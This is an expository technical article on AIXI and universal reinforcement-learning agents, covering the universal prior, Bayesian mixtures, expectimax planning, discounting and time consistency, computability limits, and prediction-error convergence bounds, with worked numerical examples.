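# Planning and Long-Run Behaviour of AIXI and Other Universal Reinforcement-Learning Agents

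## Agents, environments and the universal prior

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Universal reinforcement learning studies agents that initially assume almost nothing about their world except that a computer could simulate it. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and developed in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The current textbook is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024).

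No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the theory leaves out limits on computation by design. Hutter (2003) observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. The agent would still have to learn what its world is like and decide how much reward to give up to do so.

Researchers disagree about whether AIXI is optimal. Hutter saw strong arguments for calling it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) examined the known notions of optimality and found none that is objective, non-trivial and true of AIXI. The disagreement is about what "optimal" can mean for an agent that does not initially know its environment, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

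### The cycle of action and percept

At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and data packets, the observations are readings from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

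In this theory, an environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and assigns a probability to each possible next percept. Most work in reinforcement learning uses a narrower model, the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation is then called the "state", since it contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future.

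In much of ordinary life, the current observation doesn't contain everything an agent needs to know. A shopper has to remember what is missing at home, because nothing in the supermarket shows it. A door with a keypad looks the same before and after someone has typed the first three digits of the code. Another learner in the environment may react to something that happened ten thousand steps ago.

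Learning algorithms for Markov decision processes typically rely on visiting each state many times. In this more general setting, where the whole history serves as the state, no state occurs twice, so the agent has to learn the rule that generates the percepts instead.

A policy is a rule that maps the history to the agent's next action, or to a probability for each action. From here on, the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true environment, written μ, belongs to the class of environments that the agent considers. The model also places the agent outside its environment, so the two interact only through actions and percepts. As Leike notes, this fits a program that plays Go. It fits a real machine less well, since the machine is part of the world it acts on.

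### Value and the effective horizon

An agent that runs for ever can collect an infinite amount of reward, and infinite totals are hard to compare. The theory therefore attaches to each step t a discount weight γₜ, and requires the weights to have a finite total. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onwards, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … . The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that leads up to step t, is

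V(π, ν; h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the futures that π and ν can produce together from h, each counted by its probability.

Dividing by Γₜ normalises the value, keeping it on the same scale from 0 to 1 at every step. A policy that receives a reward of 1/2 at each step always has value 1/2. Cohen, Catt and Hutter pointed out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that without the division, the value of every policy would shrink to 0 over time and all results about long-run convergence would become trivial.

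The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent has reason to look. For a tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most ε. Under geometric discounting, that ratio is γᵏ. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the effective horizon is 66 steps, because 0.9⁶⁵ is about 0.00106 and 0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.00096. All later rewards together add less than 0.001 to the value, even if each is the maximum. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the horizon is 688 steps.

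A geometric discounter's horizon stays the same length, but other discount functions make it grow. With γₜ = 1/t², an agent must look about 900 steps ahead at step 100 to cover nine tenths of the remaining weight, and about 90,000 steps ahead at step 10,000. Such an agent becomes more patient with age, and its experiments may have to last longer and longer to give conclusive results. Several theorems in this field hold for one kind of horizon and fail for another.

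### The mixture and its weights

If the agent knew μ, it would only have to look for the policy with the highest value in μ. It doesn't know μ, and Hutter's central idea was to plan with a substitute. The agent keeps a countable class of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a positive starting weight w(ν). The mixture is the weighted sum

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

For any sequence of actions, ξ assigns a sequence of percepts the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidate environments assign to it. The mixture is itself an environment, since it gives a probability for the next percept based on the history and the latest action. The agent can therefore plan in ξ as it would in a known environment.

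The agent learns by updating the weights with Bayes' rule. After each percept, it multiplies the weight of each candidate environment ν by the probability ν assigned to that percept, then divides by the probability assigned by the weighted average ξ. A candidate's weight rises if it assigned the percept a higher probability than ξ did, and falls if it assigned a lower one.

An example with two environments shows how the weights change. A machine has a red button and a green one. In environment A, red gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives 0. In environment B, red gives 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives 0. Green always gives 0.6 in both. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each environment, presses red and receives 1. The mixture assigned this percept a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the new weight of A is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the weight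 of B drops to 0.2. The mixture's probability that red will give 1 on the next press is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it does, the weight of A rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

Pressing green leaves the weights unchanged, however many times the agent does it, because both environments predict 0.6 with certainty and the percept therefore gives no evidence for one over the other.

A policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the candidates, using their current weights. Before the first press, "always red" has value 0.5 in the mixture and "always green" has 0.6. After one lucky press of red, the value of "always red" rises to 0.68, above that of "always green".

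In this example, a surprising percept only shifts weight among the candidates. A deterministic candidate, however, allows exactly one percept at each point, so a single wrong prediction removes it permanently.

### Solomonoff's prior and the definition of AIXI

The two weights of 0.5 were arbitrary. For an infinite class, the agent needs a general rule for assigning weights. AIXI takes its rule from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s developed a theory of prediction based on the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

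The universal prior gives an environment ν a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) credits the ideas behind this prior to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

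There is another way to arrive at nearly the same thing. Feed a computer with fair coin tosses as its program. The tosses spell out any particular program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs come up far more often than long ones. The probability that the computer then prints a given sequence is a universal prediction for that sequence. In the case of plain sequence prediction, according to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), it agrees with the weighted sum up to a constant factor. (Some programs stop printing or run for ever in silence, so these probabilities can add up to slightly less than 1. The theory has a name for such objects, semimeasures, and mostly handles them like ordinary probabilities.)

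Program length depends on the language, so the theory measures all programs on one reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate every other. Switching to another reference machine changes any complexity by at most c bits, the length of the translator between the two, and any weight by at most a factor of 2^c. This bound is constant but can be large. For a 100-bit translator, it exceeds 10³⁰. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) warns that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

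The class of candidate environments is enormous. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the usual assumptions of machine learning, such as that the environment's rules stay fixed over time or that the agent can always return to an earlier state. The class of computable environments requires neither, but it does require that some program can compute the true environment. Leike defends this requirement on physical grounds, arguing that a region of finite volume and finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information and pass through only finitely many states per unit of time. This argument relies on current physics and could be wrong, but the assumption of computability is much weaker than the ones it replaces.

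*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ, meaning the policy with the highest value there. ξ contains all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent earns a higher expected reward on average under these weights, although AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment.

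### The suboptimality gap, traps and regret

An agent lives in one environment, though, and an average over all of them may say little about how it fares there. The suboptimality gap compares the agent with the best it could do in μ:

gap(h) = (highest value that any policy has in μ after h) − V(π, μ; h)

If A is the true environment of the button machine, an agent that always presses green has a gap of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at every step. The agent can't compute this gap because it doesn't know μ.

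A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap between its value and the optimal value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, this convergence can be defined in several ways. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a strong version and a weak one, and Leike also uses a version in mean.

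- Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability one. An agent that experiments for a thousand steps, identifies its environment correctly and follows the best policy ever after meets it.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap to go to zero. Picture an agent that at each step t starts a costly experiment of several steps with probability 1/t. The chance of catching it in the middle of an experiment goes to zero, yet it almost surely starts infinitely many of them, so it fails the strong test.
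- Weak asymptotic optimality requires the running average of the gap to go to zero with probability one. An agent with a fixed effective horizon that experiments briefly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on meets it: by step 1,024 it has run only eleven experiments. It fails the test in mean, because at each of those dates the gap is certain.

The two lower grades of optimality allow an agent to keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the mistakes become rare. Lattimore and Hutter note that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, whereas a weakly optimal one may explore forever with decreasing frequency.

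Every one of these grades measures the gap from the agent's current history, so an agent can satisfy them even after an irreversible mistake. Suppose the agent's first action is to choose between two doors. Behind one it receives reward 1 for ever, and behind the other reward 0 for ever, whatever it does next. The bad door is a trap, a situation from which the agent can never regain the value it could have had before. Once inside, the best possible value and the agent's value are both 0, so the gap is 0. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) acknowledge in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and receives nothing afterwards, counts as asymptotically optimal.

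Regret measures damage that the gap leaves out. It is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy up to step m, minus that of the agent's policy. In the trap, regret grows by 1 at every step.

Regret is also a much harder criterion to satisfy. If the left door is the good one in one environment and the right door is the good one in another, and nothing distinguishes the two in advance, an agent that goes left has a regret of 0 after 1,000 steps in one environment and 1,000 in the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 500 in both. No learning method can do better in both environments, because the evidence arrives after the choice. No agent can therefore guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than time in a class with traps like these, which is why the field so often settles for asymptotic optimality despite its blind spot.

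### Predicting well, knowing one's value, acting best

A learning agent can predict well and know the value of what it does without acting optimally. Suppose A is the true environment in the button machine example, and consider again the agent that always presses green. It predicts perfectly, expecting 0.6 and receiving 0.6, even though it does not know whether it is in A or B. It also estimates its own value perfectly, since "always green" is worth 0.6 in both the mixture and A. But it still earns 0.2 less at every step than the best policy in A.

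The agent's beliefs about green are on-policy predictions, which concern the actions it takes. Its belief that red gives a reward half the time is an off-policy prediction, which concerns an action it doesn't take. That belief is wrong, and the agent's experience will never correct it.

Good prediction doesn't always lead to correct values, because value depends on everything within the effective horizon, and a forecast can be right about the next percept but wrong about the distant future. In Leike's results, it is enough for predictions to become accurate over any fixed number of steps ahead when the horizon is bounded. When the horizon grows without limit, the guarantee requires accuracy about the whole future.

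The larger difficulty is getting from knowing the value of one's own policy to acting optimally. Some classes of environments remove this difficulty. If every environment in the class displayed the red button's odds on a screen after each press of the green button, the agent would learn about red without pressing it. In the class of all computable environments, an agent can't count on such a screen. It generally has to press red to learn what reward red gives, and in some of those environments red is the trap.

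## How AIXI plans by expectimax

AIXI decides whether to try an unfamiliar action by computing that action's value. It computes the value by expectimax, which alternates a maximum over the agent's own actions with an average over the percepts that could follow each action. A chess program searches a similar tree but uses the opponent's best reply instead of an average.

### The planning equation

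Write V(h) for the highest value that any policy has in the mixture ξ after a history h that leads up to step t. It satisfies

V(h) = max(a) Σ(e) ξ(e | h, a) · [ γₜr + Γₜ₊₁V(hae) ] / Γₜ

The brackets after "max" and "Σ" show that the maximum is over all actions a and the sum is over all percepts e. The percept e contains the reward r, and hae is the history h extended by a and e. The expression in square brackets combines the immediate reward with the value of everything afterwards. The sum averages this expression over the possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. Under geometric discounting, the immediate reward has weight 1 − γ and the rest of the future has weight γ.

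V appears on both sides, so the agent needs the value one step later before it can work out the value now. Hutter stopped this regress at a fixed last step m, after which the value is 0, and added up the rewards without discounting. Substituting the equation into itself until it reaches m gives the best-known form of AIXI:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [ rₜ + … + rₘ ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

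The last sum runs over every program q that outputs exactly the percepts e₁ … eₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

The "arg max" at the left of the formula means that the agent takes the action that maximises the expression to its right. The agent can't choose the percept eₜ, so the first sum covers all possible values of eₜ. The next maximum is to the right of that sum, so the agent chooses aₜ₊₁ after seeing eₜ and can choose differently after different percepts. If all the maxima were at the front, the agent would commit to a fixed list of actions and couldn't use what it observed along the way. Maxima and sums alternate up to step m, and each complete branch contributes its total reward multiplied by a weight.

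That weight is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in the universal prior, over every program q that reproduces both the whole real past and the imagined future on this branch. The equation has no separate learning step, because any program that got a past percept wrong is excluded. Dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would turn the weights into probabilities. Hutter left this division out because the total is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action ranks highest.

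With two actions and two percepts, the expectimax tree has about a million branches after 10 steps and about a trillion after 20. Practical approximations either sample the tree with Monte Carlo tree search or look one step ahead and rely on a learned model of the agent's own later behaviour.

### Learning inside the plan

AIXI also uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of the candidate environments along the branches it imagines, so at every node of the planning tree it plans with the beliefs it would hold if it got there. The value of an experiment therefore includes the reward the agent expects to gain by using the result, and AIXI needs no bonus for curiosity.

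For example, an agent might choose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action always gives a reward of 1 in environment A, which has prior weight w, and always gives 0 in environment B, which has prior weight 1 − w. The agent learns which environment it is in by trying the risky action once.

If the try pays 1, the agent keeps taking the risky action and its value is 1. If the try pays 0, the agent returns to the safe action, having lost only the first step, and its value is γ/2. Before the try, the value of trying is therefore

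w + (1 − w)γ/2

The safe action for ever is worth 0.5. Trying beats it whenever w exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which for γ = 0.9 is about 0.09. (Postponing the try never helps. If trying is worth more than 0.5, each step of delay just swaps some of that value for a payment of 0.5.)

At w = 0.2, trying the risky action is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, so the agent tries it. An agent that froze its weights while planning would value the action at 0.2 and not take it. A more patient agent tries at lower weights, and with γ = 0.99 a weight of about 0.01 is enough. But for any γ below 1, there are weights so small that the agent never tries, even though it would lose only one reward of 0.5 if the try failed.

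Now suppose B is a trap, where trying the risky action once gives a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. The second term vanishes because the agent can't recover from a failed try, so trying is worth only w. The agent therefore tries the risky action only if w is above 0.5. This threshold is the same for every γ, so making the agent more patient no longer makes it more willing to try.

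At w = 0.2 the agent therefore always takes the safe action. This action gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the weights stay at 0.2 and 0.8 and the agent never learns which environment it is in. If A is the true environment, the agent gets 0.5 less than it could at every step, a total loss of 500 after 1,000 steps.

It is hard to call this a planning error, because under the agent's own weights, trying has a four-in-five chance of ending in permanent ruin. The loss comes from the weights, which come from program lengths. If A and B are the only candidates and B's program is two bits shorter than A's, B gets four times A's weight and w is 0.2.

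AIXI's class contains both the harmless B and the trap. Suppose A keeps its weight of 0.2, the trap has weight v, and the harmless B has the remaining 0.8 − v. With γ = 0.9, trying is worth 0.56 − 0.45v. A trap weight of about 0.13 is enough to stop the agent from trying, even though the harmless B is then five times as likely as the trap.

### How far ahead to look

Hutter described the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice left in AIXI. A horizon of one step is too short. For example, a chess agent that is rewarded only for winning plays terribly if it looks just one move ahead. There are three usual ways to set a longer horizon. An agent with a fixed lifetime adds up all rewards until a last step m. An agent with a moving horizon adds up the next H rewards at every step. The third way is discounting, which V(h) already uses.

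A fixed lifetime m is simple, but the designer has to know it in advance. Hutter pointed out that this is rarely possible, because how long people want to run an agent depends on how well it does. Letting m go to infinity instead can also fail. In Hutter's counterexample, an agent can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, and its reward is 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. As the lifetime grows without limit, the agent puts off its first holiday for ever and gets no reward. This would happen even if the agent knew the true environment, so the failure has nothing to do with learning.

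A subtler problem with moving horizons is that the agent may not follow its own plan. The expectimax tree contains a maximum over tomorrow's actions, which the agent computes with today's weights on future rewards. Tomorrow's agent may use different weights and so choose a different action. Many people are inconsistent in the same way. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Weights of 1/(1 + delay in days) produce this reversal. At first the weighted value of the $110 is 110/32, or about 3.4, and that of the $100 is 100/31, or about 3.2. Thirty days later the $110 has a weighted value of 55 and the $100 has a weighted value of 100.

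Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which schemes avoid such reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They call a scheme time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent later carries out what it planned earlier. Their theorem says that this holds exactly when

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards

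with some positive factor αₖ for each k. The agent's overall scale may change as it ages, but the relative weights of any two future dates may not.

One half of the proof is easy, because multiplying all weights by the same factor doesn't change which policy is best. In the other half, the agent chooses between a reward at step t₁ and another at step t₂, sized so that it is indifferent at step 1. If the relative weights of those two steps have changed by step k, the agent is no longer indifferent, and slightly adjusting the rewards makes its preference at step k differ from its preference at step 1.

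| Scheme | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Yes |
| Geometric | γᵗ | Yes |
| Power of the date | 1/t² | Yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), with κ a positive constant | No |

If the weight may depend only on the delay t − k, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice, as the economist Robert Strotz found in 1955. More choices are consistent if the weight may also depend on the date. The value function V(h) gives each date t a fixed weight γₜ, so an agent that maximises it is consistent, and dividing by Γₜ only supplies the factor αₖ.

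Hutter suggested that an agent might look ahead about as far as it has already lived, as people of forty seldom plan for more than the next forty years. A moving cutoff of that length makes the agent's plans inconsistent over time. Discounting each reward by a power of its date gives roughly the same growing foresight without the inconsistency. Hutter preferred to weight the reward at time t by 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number t. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

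Time inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can go right for no reward or go up for a single reward, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent with a moving horizon of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and goes right, planning to go up next time. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and goes right again. It repeats this forever and never receives a reward. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 goes up at step 3 and receives a reward of 3/4.

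An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose a policy that none of them has a reason to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a policy always exists under their conditions, but it need not be unique. The example has two such policies. One goes up at odd steps and earns 1/2, and the other goes up at even steps and earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter took this as another reason to use a consistent scheme.

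Game-playing programs routinely search to a fixed depth without such disasters, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that few games have rewards that keep receding like this. They also proved that small inconsistencies cause only small losses. The agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, as is cutting off the search tree at a large enough depth.

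*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared a time-consistent learning algorithm with an inconsistent one on 50 Atari video games. Both received the current time step as an input, so the comparison isolates the effect of consistency fairly well. The consistent algorithm had a modest advantage, scoring higher in 33 games when averaged over three training runs per game. Both algorithms used ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which is very different from AIXI.

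### When the probabilities add up to less than one

Some candidate programs eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). The probabilities that AIXI's mixture assigns to all possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1, for example 0.97, and a planner needs some way to handle the missing 0.03.

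The unrolled equation mishandles rewards received before an environment ends. It multiplies the whole reward of a branch by the weight of programs that keep going until step m, so it leaves out rewards from any interaction that ends sooner. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme case for the infinite-horizon version. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε, and the environment continues for ever with no further reward. The unrolled form assigns the first action a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. This amounts to assuming that the agent will survive for ever. The recursive equation counts each reward as it arrives, so an agent using it chooses the first action. The two forms agree for environments that are certain never to end.

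The missing probability still needs an interpretation in the recursive form. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted it as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that, under the recursive value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives reward 0 for ever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore as bad as the worst possible future, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value.

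If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best future available. Martin and colleagues proved that with negative rewards the same agent no longer tries to preserve itself and takes an action that leads to certain death whenever it has one. Subtracting a constant from all rewards would not change the best policy if the environment's probabilities added up to one.

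AIXI's belief in its own mortality also changes with experience. Every percept it receives is evidence against the candidates that predicted none, so its estimated chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. Its estimate for actions it doesn't take can stay high. As in the safe-or-risky example, with death in place of the trap, the agent can survive the safe action for a long time without learning anything about the risky one.

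Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability has much to do with death. A program that stops producing output may just be a poor predictor with no further predictions to offer. They instead interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's ignorance about how to distribute that probability over the possible continuations. The agent considers every way of distributing it and values a policy by the worst one. It calculates this value with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to one.

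When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, so the ignorance and death interpretations lead to the same plan. Otherwise the plans can differ. In an environment from Wyeth and Hutter's paper, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Action 1 always gives 1, and action 2 gives 2 but each time has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1.

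- If ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent prefers action 1.
- If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step. Action 2 is now worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.
- A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The chance of ending then drops out of the plan, and action 2 is worth 2.

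The ignorance reading also removes the suicidal behaviour, because when all rewards fall by 1, the worst continuation also falls by 1 per step and the order of the policies stays the same. The weak point of this reading is its pessimism. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst, and they leave open whether some way of rescaling is better justified.

### What a computer could approximate

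AIXI is not computable, whichever reference machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter (2017) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could use that program to give reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 for ever once it does anything else. Because this environment is computable, AIXI's mixture gives it some positive weight w. As AIXI acts in it and receives no reward, its estimate of its own value falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least w, and any deviation in it would bring reward 1 for ever. Deviating is therefore worth at least w in the mixture, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

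AIXI might still be a useful ideal if it had a weaker property, limit-computability. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum for a theory meant to guide practice, because ordinary computers can't approach a quantity that lacks it. By default, AIXI is not limit-computable, for two reasons.

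The first reason is that two actions may have equal values, and ties are hard to detect. A program can approximate both values ever more closely, but if both estimates are 0.7312 after a year of computing, the values may be equal or may differ in the hundredth decimal place. An exactly optimal policy with a fixed rule for ties depends on which is true. The second reason is that the unrolled value with an infinite horizon counts only the futures that never end, and determining whether a future ever ends is again a halting problem.

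Both problems can be avoided. A planner that accepts any action sequence whose value is within ε of the best doesn't have to detect exact ties, and one that uses the recursive value doesn't have to single out the futures that never end. The table gives the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter proved for an infinite horizon. A "level" is one step in a standard hierarchy of uncomputability, where each step adds an oracle that answers halting questions about the step below.

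| Planner | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | One level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, unrolled value | Two levels above | One level above |

In the first row, the planner can cut off the tree at the effective horizon and search the rest, so the last column needs only a finite calculation. The proof that AIXI is not limit-computable applies to the last row and uses specially built reference machines. Leike and Hutter proved a weaker lower bound for exact AIXI with the recursive value.

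If the planner lets ε shrink towards zero at any computable rate, its value in the mixture converges to that of exact AIXI. This still doesn't produce a usable program, because there is no general way to tell when the planner's guesses have settled. For some reference machines, even approximately optimal AIXI requires deciding whether certain programs halt.

ε-optimal planning also does not fix a failure to explore, because it approximates the policy that is best under the mixture. In the trap example with w = 0.2, exploring is worth 0.3 less than staying safe, so any planner with ε below 0.3 will stay safe forever, as exact AIXI does.

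## Convergence theorems for the agent's own actions

Expectimax finds the best policy in the mixture ξ, but the agent collects its rewards in the true environment μ, so the quality of the plan depends on how closely ξ matches μ. Along the path the agent actually takes, the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ. The only fact about the mixture that the proof uses is that μ has a positive starting weight w_μ. The result also limits the ways in which AIXI can keep acting badly.

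### A limit on the total prediction error

Let μ(h) be the probability that μ produces the history h when the agent's policy chooses the actions, and let ξ(h) be the probability of h in the mixture under the same policy. The mixture is a weighted sum with no negative terms, and one of its terms is w_μ · μ(h). Therefore

ξ(h) ≥ w_μ · μ(h)

for every history h. The literature calls this property dominance. If w_μ is 2⁻²⁰, the mixture may give the actual history a lower probability than μ does, but never less than about a millionth of it.

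It follows that ln(μ(h)/ξ(h)) is at most ln(1/w_μ), however long h is. The probability of a history is a product of one-step probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. (The probabilities of the agent's own actions are the same in μ(h) and ξ(h), so they cancel.) The average of the term for step t, over the percepts that μ can produce there, is

dₜ = Σ(e) μ(e) · ln( μ(e) / ξ(e) )

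where μ(e) and ξ(e) are the probabilities of the percept e given everything that came before it. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is never negative. The expected sum of all the dₜ, over an unlimited lifetime, is therefore at most ln(1/w_μ).

A standard inequality says that dₜ is at least as large as the squared prediction error sₜ, which is the sum of (μ(e) − ξ(e))² over all percepts e. Hence

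E[ s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ)

Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind for sequence prediction in 1978. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, the same bound applies to several other measures of error, including half the squared extra loss of a decision-maker who relies on ξ instead of μ.

For w_μ = 2⁻²⁰, the limit on the total expected squared error is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. Each step with a squared error above 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such steps over the agent's lifetime is at most about 1,390. With two possible percepts, a squared error of 0.01 means that each probability is off by about 0.07. Each extra bit in the shortest program for μ raises the limit by ln 2, which allows about 69 more such steps. If that program is a million bits long, the limit allows about 69 million such steps, which would take a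 robot that acts once a second more than two years.

In the button machine, suppose A is the true environment and the agent always presses red. The starting weight of A is 0.5, so the total expected squared error is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. At the first press, the mixture assigns reward a probability of 0.5, while the true probability is 0.8, so the squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the press gives a reward, the mixture's probability rises to 0.68 and the next squared error is 0.03. If it doesn't, the probability drops to 0.32 and the next squared error is 0.46. An unlucky percept can make the forecasts worse for a while. The expected error at the second press is about 0.12, which leaves at most 0.40 for all later presses.

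The bound limits how many errors there are but not when they happen. Leike gives a simple version for deterministic environments. Whenever the mixture's most likely percept turns out wrong, the mixture gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) falls by at least half. Dominance keeps that ratio at or above w_μ, so for w_μ = 2⁻²⁰ this can happen at most 20 times. But the twentieth error may come very late. For example, an environment that gives reward 1 until step one million and 0 afterwards is indistinguishable until then from a simpler one that always gives reward 1.

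All this concerns averages, and an unlucky agent might do much worse. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the dₜ is at most

e · ln(6/δ) · ( ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_μ) )

where e is here the number 2.718…. For δ = 0.01 and w_μ = 2⁻²⁰, this comes to about 333. That is 24 times the limit on the average, but the average alone would only guarantee 1,386 at the same level of confidence.

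Part of the guarantee holds even if μ is not in the class. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, restate dominance for any data sequence, even one that an adversary picks. A predictor's log loss is the sum of log(1/p) over the symbols that occurred, where p is the probability it gave to each. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any candidate ν by at most log(1/w(ν)). They add that constants like this become large when the mixture is compared with specialised methods that exploit background information. The results below require μ to be in the class.

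### Agreement about the whole future

A plan depends on more than the next percept. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) compare predictions over longer stretches using the k-step variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two processes give to the same event in the next k steps, such as "at least three rewards of 1". Its limit as k grows is the total variation distance, which also covers events with no deadline, such as "from some point on, the reward is always 0".

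A learner's predictions can become accurate over every fixed number of future steps yet stay wrong about events that depend on the whole infinite future. One of Leike's examples is Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias, which predicts heads with a probability roughly equal to the fraction of heads so far. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the rule's forecasts for the next ten tosses become arbitrarily accurate, and the long-run fraction of heads will almost surely be exactly 0.7. But the rule is equivalent to starting with belief spread evenly over all possible biases, so it gives any single long-run fraction, including 0.7, probability 0, and no number of tosses changes that.

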